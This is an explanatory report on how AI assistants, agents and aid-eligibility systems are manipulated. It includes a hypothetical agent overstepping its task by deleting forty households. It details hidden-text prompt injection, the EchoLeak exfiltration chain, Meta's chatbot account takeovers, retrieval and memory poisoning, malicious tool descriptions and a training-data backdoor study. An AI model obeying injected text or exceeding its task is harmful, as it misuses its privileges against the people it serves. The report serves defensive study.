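# Protecting AI in enterprises and humanitarian aid from adversarial manipulation

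## AI in companies and aid agencies, and who would manipulate it

Companies, public bodies and aid agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarise documents, answer questions from the public, rank applicants for help, check identities and forecast crises. Adversarial manipulation means deliberately shaping what such a system reads, measures or learns from so that it gives the result the manipulator wants. Because these systems are built to take in material such as emails, forms and survey answers, a manipulator may need only to submit some, whereas an ordinary intruder needs a stolen password or a flaw in the software.

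Aid agencies came to AI late. According to Spencer (2024), in *Humanitarian AI revisited*, only a handful were exploring it in 2021, but by May 2024 dozens were reportedly building applications or designing pilots. Their funding has since shrunk. An opinion article in The National, *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?* (2026), reports that official humanitarian aid fell 36% in 2025, to $15 billion, and that agencies have shed a third of their staff. This leaves fewer staff to check the AI's output and more people in need who are not covered by aid programmes.

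### What the systems do

Most of the newer tools use a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a passage one fragment at a time. In a staff assistant, the software joins the operator's standing instructions, the employee's request and any attached document into a single text. The model continues that text to produce the summary, translation or draft that the employee sees. A person still decides what to do with the output, but an employee who has not read the original document must rely on the summary.

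Retrieval software searches a store of documents and gives the results to the model as the basis for its answer, so anyone who can add a file to the store can influence the answers. The Norwegian Refugee Council has an internal knowledge system of this kind, according to *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI* (Coppi, 2026), a study for the digital rights group Access Now that draws on 70 interviews.

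Aid recipients (people registered for or seeking humanitarian assistance) use the same technology through public chatbots. According to Coppi, Signpost AI, a project of the International Rescue Committee, limits its automated chatbots to low-risk questions, restricts retrieval to sources that staff have vetted, and has people review the output. These precautions make sense because a refugee who asks a chatbot which office handles her claim often has no other source.

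An agent is a language model that can use software tools to take actions such as sending email or editing records. The model writes a command in a fixed format, and ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then continues from there, repeating the process as needed until the task ends. An incoming email can therefore lead to a changed record without an employee reviewing any of the steps.

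Eligibility scores, an older technique, are numbers computed from observed traits or behaviour to decide who receives aid. Typically, surveyors measure the living standards of a sample of households in detail, and a statistical method finds which easily observed traits correlate with poverty. The agency then scores every applicant with the resulting formula and uses a cut-off to decide whom to pay.

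A biometric check turns a fingerprint, iris or face into a set of numbers and measures how closely it resembles a stored set. The match is never certain, so the operator chooses how much similarity is enough. A stricter setting admits fewer impostors but turns away more genuine people. At a distribution point, the software compares one person with one record to confirm that whoever collects the money is the person who registered. Deduplication, checking that a person has not already registered in the same aid programme, requires a comparison with every record. The chief data officer of the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) told Mukherjee (2026), in *AI is an accelerator, not replacement for humans*, that the agency does this with photographs across millions of records.

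Crisis forecasts direct aid to places rather than to individuals. WFP's HungerMap Live combines data on rainfall, flood risk, market prices, conflict and nutrition to estimate where hunger will worsen. UN News' *In Somalia, AI Is Helping Deliver Food to Hungry Families* describes how the platform helped staff identify the district of Burhakaba, where WFP then gave food to 48,000 people. In Somalia, people use the forecast to help them decide which communities come first. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash, is piloting a more direct use, in which a flood forecast triggers the payments.

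Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, divide an AI system into a training environment, where the model learns, and an operation environment, where it receives inputs from people, sensors and other software. Manipulation can enter through either:

- Data poisoning means planting false or malicious material in the data a model learns from or retrieves from.
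- Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its operator did not authorise. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places that text in material the model will read, such as an email, a file or a web page.
- Gaming means changing or misreporting one's traits or behaviour to obtain a better decision from a known or guessed rule. It needs no technical skill.

The two environments often connect. Kiribuchi and colleagues assume that operators feed data from daily use back into training. If so, a false registration this year can also distort next year's model.

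### How many organisations use them

The most cited figures on AI use in aid come from the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence in 2025?* (2025), a survey of 2,539 people in 144 countries and territories. It found that 93% of respondents had used AI tools and 8% reported that AI was widely integrated in their organisations. Coppi repeats the 8% as a share of organisations, but it is a share of respondents, many of whom may work for the same few employers. The Academy, which trains aid workers, recruited largely through its own networks and warns that its respondents were probably more at ease with technology than the wider workforce.

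A follow-up survey in January 2026, Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026), drew 1,729 responses. Of these respondents, 95.3% had used AI for work, but only 9.0% reported that it was widely integrated in their organisation. Changes of one or two points between self-selected samples mean little, but the gap between personal and organisational use is far too large for sampling to explain. Only 23.3% knew of a formal AI policy where they worked, with 39% in UN agencies and 13% in local organisations. An agency whose staff use AI without a formal policy may not know which of its documents pass through a language model, let alone who wrote them.

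The same survey found 29.8% using AI agents, which the Academy describes there as technology that takes actions for its users. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's later article *How are humanitarians using AI in 2026?* (2026) calls them "custom-built AI agents", a term many people use for a chatbot with saved instructions that can't change anything outside the conversation. The share of aid workers whose software can edit a record or send a message is therefore probably lower than 29.8%.

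Estimates of how many companies use AI vary widely between surveys. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026, and *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten worked for organisations that regularly used AI in at least one business function. Forty per cent of those at organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more said their employers were scaling AI agents, against 22% at smaller ones. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which draws on a nationally representative survey, reports much lower use. As of 3 May 2026, 19.8% of American businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks, as had 37% of those with at least 250 employees.

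The two surveys differ mainly in whom they covered. Over a third of McKinsey's respondents came from billion-dollar organisations, while most businesses are small. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. None of these figures measures exposure to manipulation, which depends on what a system reads and what it can change. Most of the aid systems Coppi mapped were still at the pilot stage, with biometrics the main exception.

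### An invented agency

Tamarisk Relief is a fictional aid agency, and all figures about it are invented. It pays monthly cash to 10,000 households in a district where many more apply, and it runs four AI systems.

Its assistant reads partner organisations' reports of births, deaths and moves, and can edit the payment list to match. Its eligibility score gives a household two points for each child under five, three points if no adult has paid work and one point for an earthen floor, and a household needs at least six to qualify. (Real formulas use many more traits.) A family with two small children and no earner scores 7 and receives the cash, but one with two small children, an earthen floor and a father who sells firewood scores 5 and does not. At the pay point, a fingerprint check compares each person collecting cash with the registered record. A public chatbot answers applicants' questions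 from the agency's published guidance.

Tamarisk does not let its partners edit the payment list, but the assistant can edit it and acts on what partners write. The assistant could therefore become what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

### Who manipulates, and for what

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy of attacks on AI published by NIST, the American standards institute. According to the OECD's summary, it classifies attackers by their goals, their access and their knowledge of the system. The people who might manipulate a body like Tamarisk also differ in these three ways.

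Criminals want money, so at Tamarisk they would try to redirect payments to accounts they control. At a company, they would target invoices and supplier bank details. They usually start outside the organisation, able only to send something in, and they can try the same trick on hundreds of organisations at once. Competitors want to influence decisions. A bidder may try to make a purchasing assistant rank its tender first, or a rival seller may plant web pages for a company's research tool to retrieve.

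Insiders have access that criminals lack. A Tamarisk employee who knows the cut-off, the partner accounts and the times when nobody checks the log could add households that do not exist, and the entries would look like routine work. Corrupt intermediaries have less access than insiders but more than outside criminals. Aid passes through local officials, shopkeepers, transport contractors and community leaders, and some of them write the reports or lists that the software reads. Caribou's *User Journey Through Humanitarian Identification Systems*, a brief that follows a displaced person from registration to the collection of aid, names false confirmations of delivery, phantom recipients and altered distribution records as frauds that AI-made fakes could make easier.

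States and armed groups may care little about the cash itself. They may want to direct aid to territory they hold, keep it from a rival's territory, or discredit the agency. If an agency's forecast relies on price and conflict reports, such a group can falsify those reports without access to the agency's computers, and it can wait months for the effect.

The evidence for these threats varies widely, and Caribou calls part of its own brief "informed speculation". On fake biometrics, it cites a documented incident from outside aid, in which German activists in 2018 merged a portrait with that of an EU official and obtained a genuine passport with the result. It also cites a laboratory demonstration in which researchers used machine learning to make artificial fingerprints, called DeepMasterPrints, that exploit a scanner's tolerance for partial matches. Caribou describes the use of deepfakes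 to divert an aid convoy only as a possibility.

### People who need the aid

Some people who give false information to an aid system are hungry. The firewood seller's family misses Tamarisk's cut-off by one point. If the parents report that no adult has paid work, the score rises to 8 and they receive the cash. Their report would be false, but they may still need the money, because the score only estimates poverty and wrongly excludes some poor families. Such families are common because aid is scarce. In Somalia, WFP can reach only one in ten people in need, according to UN News.

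The family's lie differs morally from a criminal's fraud because the aid is meant for people like them. But the lie can still do harm, since Tamarisk's budget is fixed and a household that gets in with a false answer may displace a poorer one that answered honestly. Caribou similarly warns against assuming that everyone who uses a morphed photograph, which blends two faces into one, is malicious, because closed legal routes to asylum drive some people to use them. It adds that the registered person whose face goes into the blend may later lose aid or an asylum claim.

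A company loses nothing by blocking a fraudster's account, but an aid agency that removes a needy family from its list causes the harm it exists to prevent. Heavy penalties and aggressive screening therefore work against the agency's purpose even when they catch a lie. A family can learn the eligibility rule from neighbours and lie without any access to the software, so defences against prompt injection can't stop it. The usual signs of organised fraud can also mislead an aid agency. Caribou describes software that flags several identities attached to one phone or bank account. A ring of thieves produces that pattern, but so might three families who share a phone because they can afford only one.

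However, a broker who charges families for false registrations is a corrupt intermediary, no matter how much those families need aid.

### Theft, error and overreach

Data theft by ordinary intrusion is a separate problem from manipulation, because it can happen to a database that no AI system uses. *Uncovering the Humanitarian and Nonprofit Sector's AI Governance Crisis* (Nhando, 2026) recounts a cyberattack on WFP in early June 2026 that exposed names, identification numbers, phone numbers and locations from roughly 600,000 households in Gaza. Someone might later use the stolen details to impersonate a recipient, which would make the theft a tool of manipulation.

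Biometric systems can wrongly deny or delay aid even when no one is manipulating them. The National reports that Azmat, an elderly man, lost his aid because he could not update his biometrics, and that he could not reach a human decision-maker. Caribou reports repeated complaints from refugees in Kenya's Kakuma camp that failed biometric matches delay their cash. If Tamarisk's fingerprint check rejected one genuine person in a hundred, it would turn away 100 households every month. Error rates can also differ between groups. Caribou cites a 2018 study of software that guesses a person's gender, which found error rates of 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for light-skinned men. These are not error rates for identity checks.

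Suppliers can introduce errors too. The US National Eating Disorders Association offered a chatbot called Tessa that gave only pre-written answers. The company behind it then added generative AI in an upgrade, and Tessa gave users potentially harmful answers. The association took it down. Coppi reports that the association denied having been told of the change.

Error and manipulation must be measured differently. If conditions stay the same, last month's error rate is a fair guide to next month's, but an attacker looks for the inputs on which a system fails and repeats them. Testers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal in a stated test. They can infer little from this rate about adaptive attacks, which are designed or revised with knowledge of the defence they face.

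An agent can also exceed its task even when nobody has misled it. Suppose a Tamarisk employee asks the assistant to correct the spelling of names on the payment list, and it also deletes forty households whose names look alike. The families would lose the same money as they would have lost to a forged partner report, and the log would contain the same kind of edit. A limit on how many households the assistant can remove without approval would have limited the harm in both cases, whereas filtering incoming reports would have prevented only the forgery.

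## How language-model assistants and agents are manipulated

A forged partner report could change Tamarisk's payment list because a language model receives everything it works on in the same form. Before the model runs, software cuts the combined text of instructions, request and report into tokens, short fragments such as a word or part of a word, and gives each one a number. If *s* stands for the operator's instructions, *u* for the employee's request and *d* for the document, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next:

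P(next token | *s*, *u*, *d*)

All three parts enter the same calculation. The software puts markers between them, and suppliers train their models to give more weight to the operator's part. But the markers are tokens too, and training only makes some continuations more likely than others, so a sentence in *d* can still change what the model does next. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) traces prompt injection to this lack of a reliable boundary between instructions and data. Ordinary language has no equivalent of the fixed rules that database software can use to enforce such a boundary.

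Operators can't eliminate the document's influence, because a summary has to depend on the text it summarises. Many documents also contain requests that the operator wants the system to carry out. For example, when a partner asks Tamarisk to remove a household from the list because it has moved away, the assistant should do so. Whether a request is legitimate depends on who made it and what that person is allowed to ask for, and the wording may not show either.

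A partner that invents a death to free a place has lied, but this is not prompt injection, because the assistant is still doing the job Tamarisk gave it, using a false fact. Prompt injection would get the assistant to act outside that job, for example by deleting households in a village the partner does not serve.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the model, usually through a public chatbot, and can reword the message after each refusal. Indirect prompt injection needs no access to the chat. According to Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, it can enter through the model's tools as well as its documents and may work without any input from the user.

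### From a planted text to a changed record

None of the incidents and studies described below concerns an indirect prompt injection against an aid agency. Agencies may have missed such attacks or not disclosed them, but the following attack route through Tamarisk is hypothetical.

Suppose a clerk at a partner organisation takes bribes to move families up Tamarisk's waiting list and needs some vacancies. He hides a passage in his monthly report by writing it in white on a white background. Staff who open the file see only a table of births, deaths and moves, but the program that extracts the text ignores colour and passes the hidden passage to the model with the rest. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, documents this trick on live web pages, along with text shrunk to zero size or placed outside the visible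 area.

The clerk can easily get the assistant to read text planted in a partner report, because Tamarisk's staff ask it to process every report. An attacker who plants text on a web page or in a mailbox has to wait until a user's question leads the assistant to retrieve it.

The passage resembles a notice from Tamarisk's own office that forty households in a neighbouring village have left the programme. If the model mistakes it for part of the task, it writes a command to delete their records. This stage is the least certain because models often ignore such passages, though how often depends on the model and the wording.

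Ordinary software then runs the command through the assistant's account. The payment system confirms that the assistant is allowed to delete households, but it doesn't check whether the clerk is, because it has no record that his text prompted the command. The assistant has become a confused deputy. The next month, forty families receive no cash, and the clerk's customers move up the list.

If the assistant could also send email, the same hidden passage might instruct it to include recipients' names and phone numbers in its reply to the partner. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) argues that data theft becomes possible whenever a system combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send information out, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". The clerk's deletion requires only malicious text and permission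 to edit, so an organisation that blocks every outgoing channel can still lose its records.

### EchoLeak and Reprompt

Researchers at Aim Security showed in January 2025 that an attacker could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending a single email. Copilot answers employees' questions from their emails and files, and more than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. The researchers named the attack EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's report.

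The attacker first sent an employee an ordinary-looking email with no attachment. Microsoft had a classifier, a program that sorts text into suspicious and harmless, to catch injected instructions, but it missed the ones in this email because the attacker had phrased them as a request to the human recipient. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question and its search brought up the email. The attacker's text and the employee's confidential material were then in the same sequence of tokens.

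The injected text led Copilot to write an answer containing a web address with confidential details in it. Copilot's software normally removed outside links from answers, but it did not catch links written in a less common format. Since a link still needs a click, the attacker had Copilot present the address as an image, which the employee's program would fetch automatically. Images were allowed only from approved sites, so the attacker used an approved Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request, and this fetch carried the details to the attacker's server. The employee saw at most a broken image, and the email had told Copilot not to cite the email as a source.

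The attack put at risk any email or file that the employee could open through Copilot. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. It fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the details became public, and customers did not have to act. Reddy and Gujral also describe changes that strip embedded images and the overlooked type of link from incoming outside content. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack against a customer.

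EchoLeak was a research demonstration against a live product, with no known victim. Reddy and Gujral overstate what happened when they call it the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system. Willison had already seen the same pattern of theft in a dozen products, though the version he describes required the victim to click a link. EchoLeak was more serious because it needed no click. Most of the steps that removed the click exploited the software around the model, such as the link filter and the list of approved sites.

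The security company Varonis found a later attack, Reprompt, that did need a click. Its report, *Reprompt* (2026), describes how one click on a genuine Microsoft link could start the theft of data from Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. The attacker's server could then send further instructions, so monitoring on the victim's computer might miss what followed. Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026, as TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports. The flaw did not affect the enterprise product, Microsoft 365 Copilot.

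### Meta's support chatbot

The attack on Meta's support chatbot in May 2026 had victims and is probably that year's most damaging documented case of outsiders manipulating a company's language model. Meta had given the chatbot the power to change the email address on an Instagram account and reset its password. Attackers simply asked it to do this for other people's accounts.

According to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*, the attackers disguised their location to appear to be in the account owner's region, then asked the chatbot to add a new email address to the account. The chatbot sent a confirmation code to that address, which verified only that the attackers had access to it, and then sent a link to reset the password. When Meta's automated identity check required more proof, some attackers reportedly used AI to turn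 the owner's public photographs into a convincing video selfie.

Meta said over 20,000 Instagram accounts were stolen (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen*). The stolen accounts included those of the Obama White House, which was dormant, the cosmetics chain Sephora and a senior member of the US Space Force. Thieves also took short, sought-after usernames and resold them on Telegram, and two were reportedly worth more than $1 million together. Jane Wong, a security researcher who once worked at Meta, said reinstating her account took five to ten minutes, but other owners could not reach a human through the regular support channels.

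According to The Decoder, Meta applied an emergency fix on the evening of 29 May. It removed the chatbot's ability to change email addresses and reset passwords instead of trying to make the model harder to persuade. On 1 June the company announced that it had resolved the problem. It declined to give Reuters more detail, and published reports of the method rely largely on researchers and journalists who studied recordings of the attack. These reports disagree on whether two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, protected users' accounts. The Decoder says the attackers bypassed it entirely, but IBTimes UK's *'The Chatbot Asked No Questions'* describes researchers as divided on the question.

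Khaleej Times' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) reports that experts told Reuters the breach was prompt injection. If so, the injection was direct, since the attackers typed to the chatbot themselves. But they may not have overridden any instruction. One recording showed little more than a polite request for something the chatbot was built to do. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift blamed Meta for giving the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". A web form with the same powers and no AI would have had the same flaw, and a confirmation sent to the old email address could have stopped the attack in either case.

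An aid agency that lets a chatbot update recipients' phone numbers would face the same problem. Tamarisk's chatbot only answers questions, using published guidance, so a person who manipulates it gets a bad answer but cannot get anyone else's money.

### Poisoned document stores

An email containing injected instructions affects the person whose assistant retrieves it. False material in a shared document store can affect everyone who asks about its subject, even if the material contains no instructions.

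Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *PoisonedRAG*. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering from retrieved documents. The software converts each question and each stored text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then retrieves the texts whose numbers are closest to the question's. A planted text therefore has to resemble the question closely enough for the software to retrieve it, and then lead the model to the attacker's answer. The researchers built each text from two parts, one for each purpose. In the simpler version, the first part was the question. A language model wrote the second part, a short passage supporting a false answer.

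The study tested 100 factual questions on each of three public collections, which held 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts. It planted five malicious texts for each question, and the system retrieved the five closest matches. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the simpler version of the attack produced the chosen false answer for 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three collections. This version required no knowledge of the retrieval software's internal workings. The size of the collections gave little protection because the system used only the texts closest to each question.

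The high figures depend partly on the set-up. The model read five texts and the attacker planted five, so planted texts could make up everything it read. The researchers also assumed that the attacker could add texts to the store and knew the target questions in advance. They did not show that anyone could get material past an organisation's editors, or that a person would act on the false answer. Vetting sources, as Signpost AI does, makes it harder to plant texts.

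Tamarisk's public chatbot would be vulnerable if its document store also took in pages from a community website. A broker could post several pages there that give his shop's address as the place to register. The agency's chatbot would then give applicants that address, and the broker could charge them for a free service. His pages would need no hidden text, and a filter that searches for instructions would find none in them.

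### Poisoned memory and tools

Some agents save notes between conversations so that users need not repeat themselves, and the model reads these notes in later sessions. A malicious document can cause the agent to save a note that continues the attack even after the document is deleted. *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory* (Rehberger, 2024) demonstrated this on the ChatGPT application for Apple computers. A web page planted a memory that made the application send the user's later conversations to an outside server, until OpenAI blocked this way of sending data out. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 four research teams demonstrated successful attacks on AI agents within ten days, one of them through poisoned memory.

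At Tamarisk, the clerk might plant a poisoned note saying that reports from his organisation need no second check. The note would have no effect that day. Months later, the assistant would process a false report without the usual query to staff, and anyone investigating would probably start with that month's report.

Attackers can also manipulate an agent through the descriptions of its tools. An agent chooses between tools by reading a short description of each one, written by the tool's supplier, and these descriptions enter the same sequence of tokens as everything else it reads. Invariant Labs (2025) demonstrated in *MCP Security Notification* that a description could contain hidden instructions to read private files and pass their contents to the tool, while the user saw only a harmless name and a simple purpose. A malicious description can also change how an agent uses its other, legitimate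 tools, so the damage may appear in a program that has no fault. A supplier may also alter the description after the customer has approved it.

Malicious add-ons can do harm without fooling the model. *First Malicious MCP in the Wild* (Koi Security, 2025) describes a real case involving a freely available add-on that let agents send email through a commercial mail service. Fifteen versions worked as promised. The next contained a line of code that secretly copied every outgoing message to an outside address. Training the model against prompt injection would not have helped, because the theft took place in ordinary code after the model had written the email as intended.

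### Poisoned training data

Attackers can also try to influence a language model before anyone installs it, because suppliers train these models on enormous amounts of public text, some of which anyone can write. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of this text, which would make larger training sets harder to poison.

Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in October 2025. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Larger models received proportionally more text, and the researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary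 text, continued with a rare trigger phrase and ended in random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present, which in this case was producing gibberish.

Planting 100 malicious documents in the training text did not work reliably, but planting 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. That model was trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it. A huge training set is therefore not enough to rule out an attack by someone who can write 250 web pages.

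The experiments did not show that 250 documents would be enough for much larger commercial models. Producing gibberish is also an easy behaviour to teach, and a backdoor that made a model approve fraudulent claims might need more documents or fail. The experiments also did not establish that an outsider could get that many documents through a supplier's data selection, or that such a backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant.

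Tamarisk, like most buyers of AI, cannot inspect the text its model was trained on. Routine testing would probably not reveal a backdoor, because the model would behave normally until someone typed the trigger. The agency has more control over the data if it trains a model further on its own past cases, because it can check who supplied them. But a partner that contributes thousands of case notes could plant malicious examples among them much more easily than on the public web.

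### What scans of the web have found

Three large searches of live or archived web pages give some idea of how often people attempt indirect prompt injection. Khodayari and colleagues ran the most detailed one, covering 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injected instructions, then checked the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about the subject. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Searches through two other services brought the total to roughly 15,400 injections. Because the method depends on known phrases, it misses attacks that are worded differently, and the EchoLeak email was written to avoid typical phrases.

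Most of these texts had purposes other than theft. Site owners themselves had placed four-fifths of the injections found in the archive, often to keep AI programs from copying their pages or to find out whether a visitor was a bot. About 1,500 of the full set were meant to improve the reputation of a person or business. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of all cases, and the most common was just a request for random numbers.

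Google searched the same public archive and published its findings in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses or repel AI programs, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the number of cases, so the increase could be a handful of pages or many. Google judged the attempts unsophisticated and found little use of the stronger data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

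Unit 42's report is more alarming than Google's and describes indirect prompt injection as "actively weaponized". Data destruction made up 14.2% of the aims it detected, second only to irrelevant output at 28.6%. Attempts to get harmful content past an AI moderator made up another 9.5%. Some pages contained instructions for an agent to pay for a subscription or send $5,000 to the page owner's account. But Unit 42 grades severity by the attacker's intent, so a hidden line telling an agent to delete a database counts as critical even if no agent obeys it. Google saw similar deletion commands and thought them unlikely to work. The two mostly agree on what is on the web but differ in how seriously they take it. Unit 42's owner, Palo Alto Networks, also sells protection against these attacks.

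Unit 42's most elaborate case was a scam advertisement for "military" glasses, which it first reported in December 2025. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement. Unit 42 calls this the first real-world bypass of an AI advertising review, but knows of no confirmed success against a review system in use. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, another security company, Forcepoint, verified ten injections on live sites, including attempts to commit financial fraud and steal access keys. These examples show that people are using injections outside laboratories, but ten examples can't show how common they are.

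Khodayari and colleagues estimated how often the texts might work by running 5,200 controlled trials in which 13 models summarised web pages containing injections. Smaller models followed the injected text in up to 8% of trials when software had reduced the page to plain text, but in only 0.2% to 1.1% when the page kept its structure. Converting a page to plain text removes the signs that a sentence came from a hidden comment rather than the article, so a developer who does this to save computing costs may also make an attack easier. The trials tested summaries, and an agent with permission to buy or delete things might behave differently. They also used the crude texts already on the web, whereas a determined attacker would refine the wording against the target model.

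Criminals may be starting to use indirect prompt injection against AI agents. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that they were developing tools to target these agents. This is evidence of intent and investment, but not of successful theft.

All these searches cover only what a scanner can reach on the internet. Google's archive leaves out most social media and pages behind a login, and no public archive contains a company's inbox or the reports that partners send to an aid agency. EchoLeak used an email, and Tamarisk's clerk would use a monthly report. To find such attempts, organisations would have to search their own mail and files, and record which documents their assistants read before each action.

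## How aid distribution is manipulated

People were manipulating aid long before agencies used language models, mostly by falsifying the records used to decide who receives it. At Tamarisk, a needs assessment determines how much aid the district gets, households are selected by eligibility score, a fingerprint check confirms who is collecting, and the agency pays whoever is on the payment list. Complaints and reports to donors should then reveal whether the money arrived. Staff at each stage tend to treat the records from the previous stage as fact, so a household invented at registration may receive cash for years.

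The damage a manipulator can do depends on which records they control. A recipient can usually alter only her own family's answers. An official, shopkeeper or staff member may handle the records of thousands of families, and an armed group can threaten the people who keep the records or simply take the goods.

### Assessments and forecasts

Before Tamarisk registers anyone, it estimates how many people in the district need help. Local authorities often supply the population figures, and an official who inflates them brings in extra aid without having to invent individual recipients.

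A forecast that triggers payments can be manipulated in a similar way. Suppose Tamarisk has promised its households an extra month's cash whenever the price of maize, averaged over ten markets, rises 40% above normal. The true average rise is 34%. If *k* of the *n* people who report prices each overstate the rise by *d* percentage points, the average goes up by *kd*/*n*. Two traders who each add 30 points raise it by 6 points to 40% and release the money, much of which families will spend in the traders' shops. If Tamarisk used the median, the middle value of the ten, two false reports could shift it by only a place or two in the ranking of honest reports.

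An armed group could do the reverse and force traders to report low prices, which would keep cash away from a rival's territory. This would be harder to notice because there would be no payment to investigate.

How hard it is to manipulate an aid forecast with false data depends on where the data comes from. Satellite measurements of rainfall are hard to falsify, but a single person with a phone can send in a false market price. The evidence that people would try comes from other fields, so the risk to aid forecasts is an inference. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) lists pollution monitoring in China among the settings where researchers have documented manipulation of a measure that carries consequences.

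### Colombia's altered poverty scores

The evidence on eligibility scores comes from social programmes. Between 1994 and 2003, Colombia's municipalities interviewed households for a Census of the Poor. A formula turned their answers about housing, utilities, education and family circumstances into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the program that calculated the scores, but each municipality decided when to hold the interviews and processed its own data.

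*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the records of about 18 million people in Colombia, where a cutoff of 47 on a poverty score determined eligibility for many social programs. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the scoring formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far more people scored just below 47 than just above it, and the gap widened over the following years. The recession of 1999 is an unlikely cause, because household surveys that had no bearing on benefits showed no such jump in 1993, 1997 or 2003. The formula itself was not responsible either. Camacho and Conover counted how many of the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers lead to each score and found nothing unusual at 47.

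When the researchers recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched. In most places, then, someone had entered false answers into the government's program rather than overwriting the final score. In one municipality, the records showed interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All of them had a score of 31, the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker. Across the country, about 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of others interviewed in the same place and month, and 97% of them fell below the cut-off.

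Camacho and Conover attribute the mass manipulation mainly to local officials, since families could hardly have arranged it among themselves. They don't rule out lying by households, and they mention stories of people hiding possessions or borrowing each other's children for the interview.

They explain the timing with a model of a local politician who wants votes and has two ways to get them. He can hold more of the interviews before an election, or he can lower the scores of people who do not qualify. His best choices are

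*n* = *kF*/*h* and *p* = *k*(1 − *F*)/*c*

where *n* is the share of interviews he holds before the election and *p* is the share of unqualified people whose scores he lowers. *F* is the share of people who qualify honestly, *h* is the cost of holding interviews early and *c* is the cost of cheating. The factor *k* grows with the value of the benefit, the rewards of office and the closeness of the race. An official who knows the formula can pick answers that produce a passing score, so publishing it to officials reduced *c*, and in the model halving *c* doubles *p*. Before then, many Colombians believed that an interview was enough to qualify, and interviews peaked around elections.

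The records fit this account. In the six months before a mayoral election, the jump at 47 was larger in municipalities where the previous race had been close, but there was no such relationship at other times. The effect was modest. A one standard deviation increase in competitiveness was associated with a 0.18 standard deviation increase in the jump.

Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of roughly 7% of the national health and social security budget. They call the 7% figure, which other researchers often repeat, a "back of the envelope" calculation. They add that some of this money may have gone to people who needed it. Lowering the score of a poor family that the formula had wrongly excluded would correct a mistake, whatever the official's motive.

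Tamarisk could run the same test by comparing its scores with those from an independent survey. An unexpectedly high number of households with exactly six points would indicate gaming, though finding out whether the families or the interviewers were responsible would take more work.

### Television sets in Indonesia

In Indonesia, researchers found that households themselves misreported information. Every few years, the government sends interviewers to about 25 million households to decide who should get cash transfers, health insurance and other help. It tells people what this census is for but keeps the formula for choosing recipients secret. In 2015, researchers worked with the government to add two questions, each with two versions assigned at random across the 34 provinces. The first asked either whether the family owned a flat-screen television or how many rooms its house had. The second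 asked about either mobile-phone SIM cards or a modern toilet. About six months later, a separate national survey asked about all four items.

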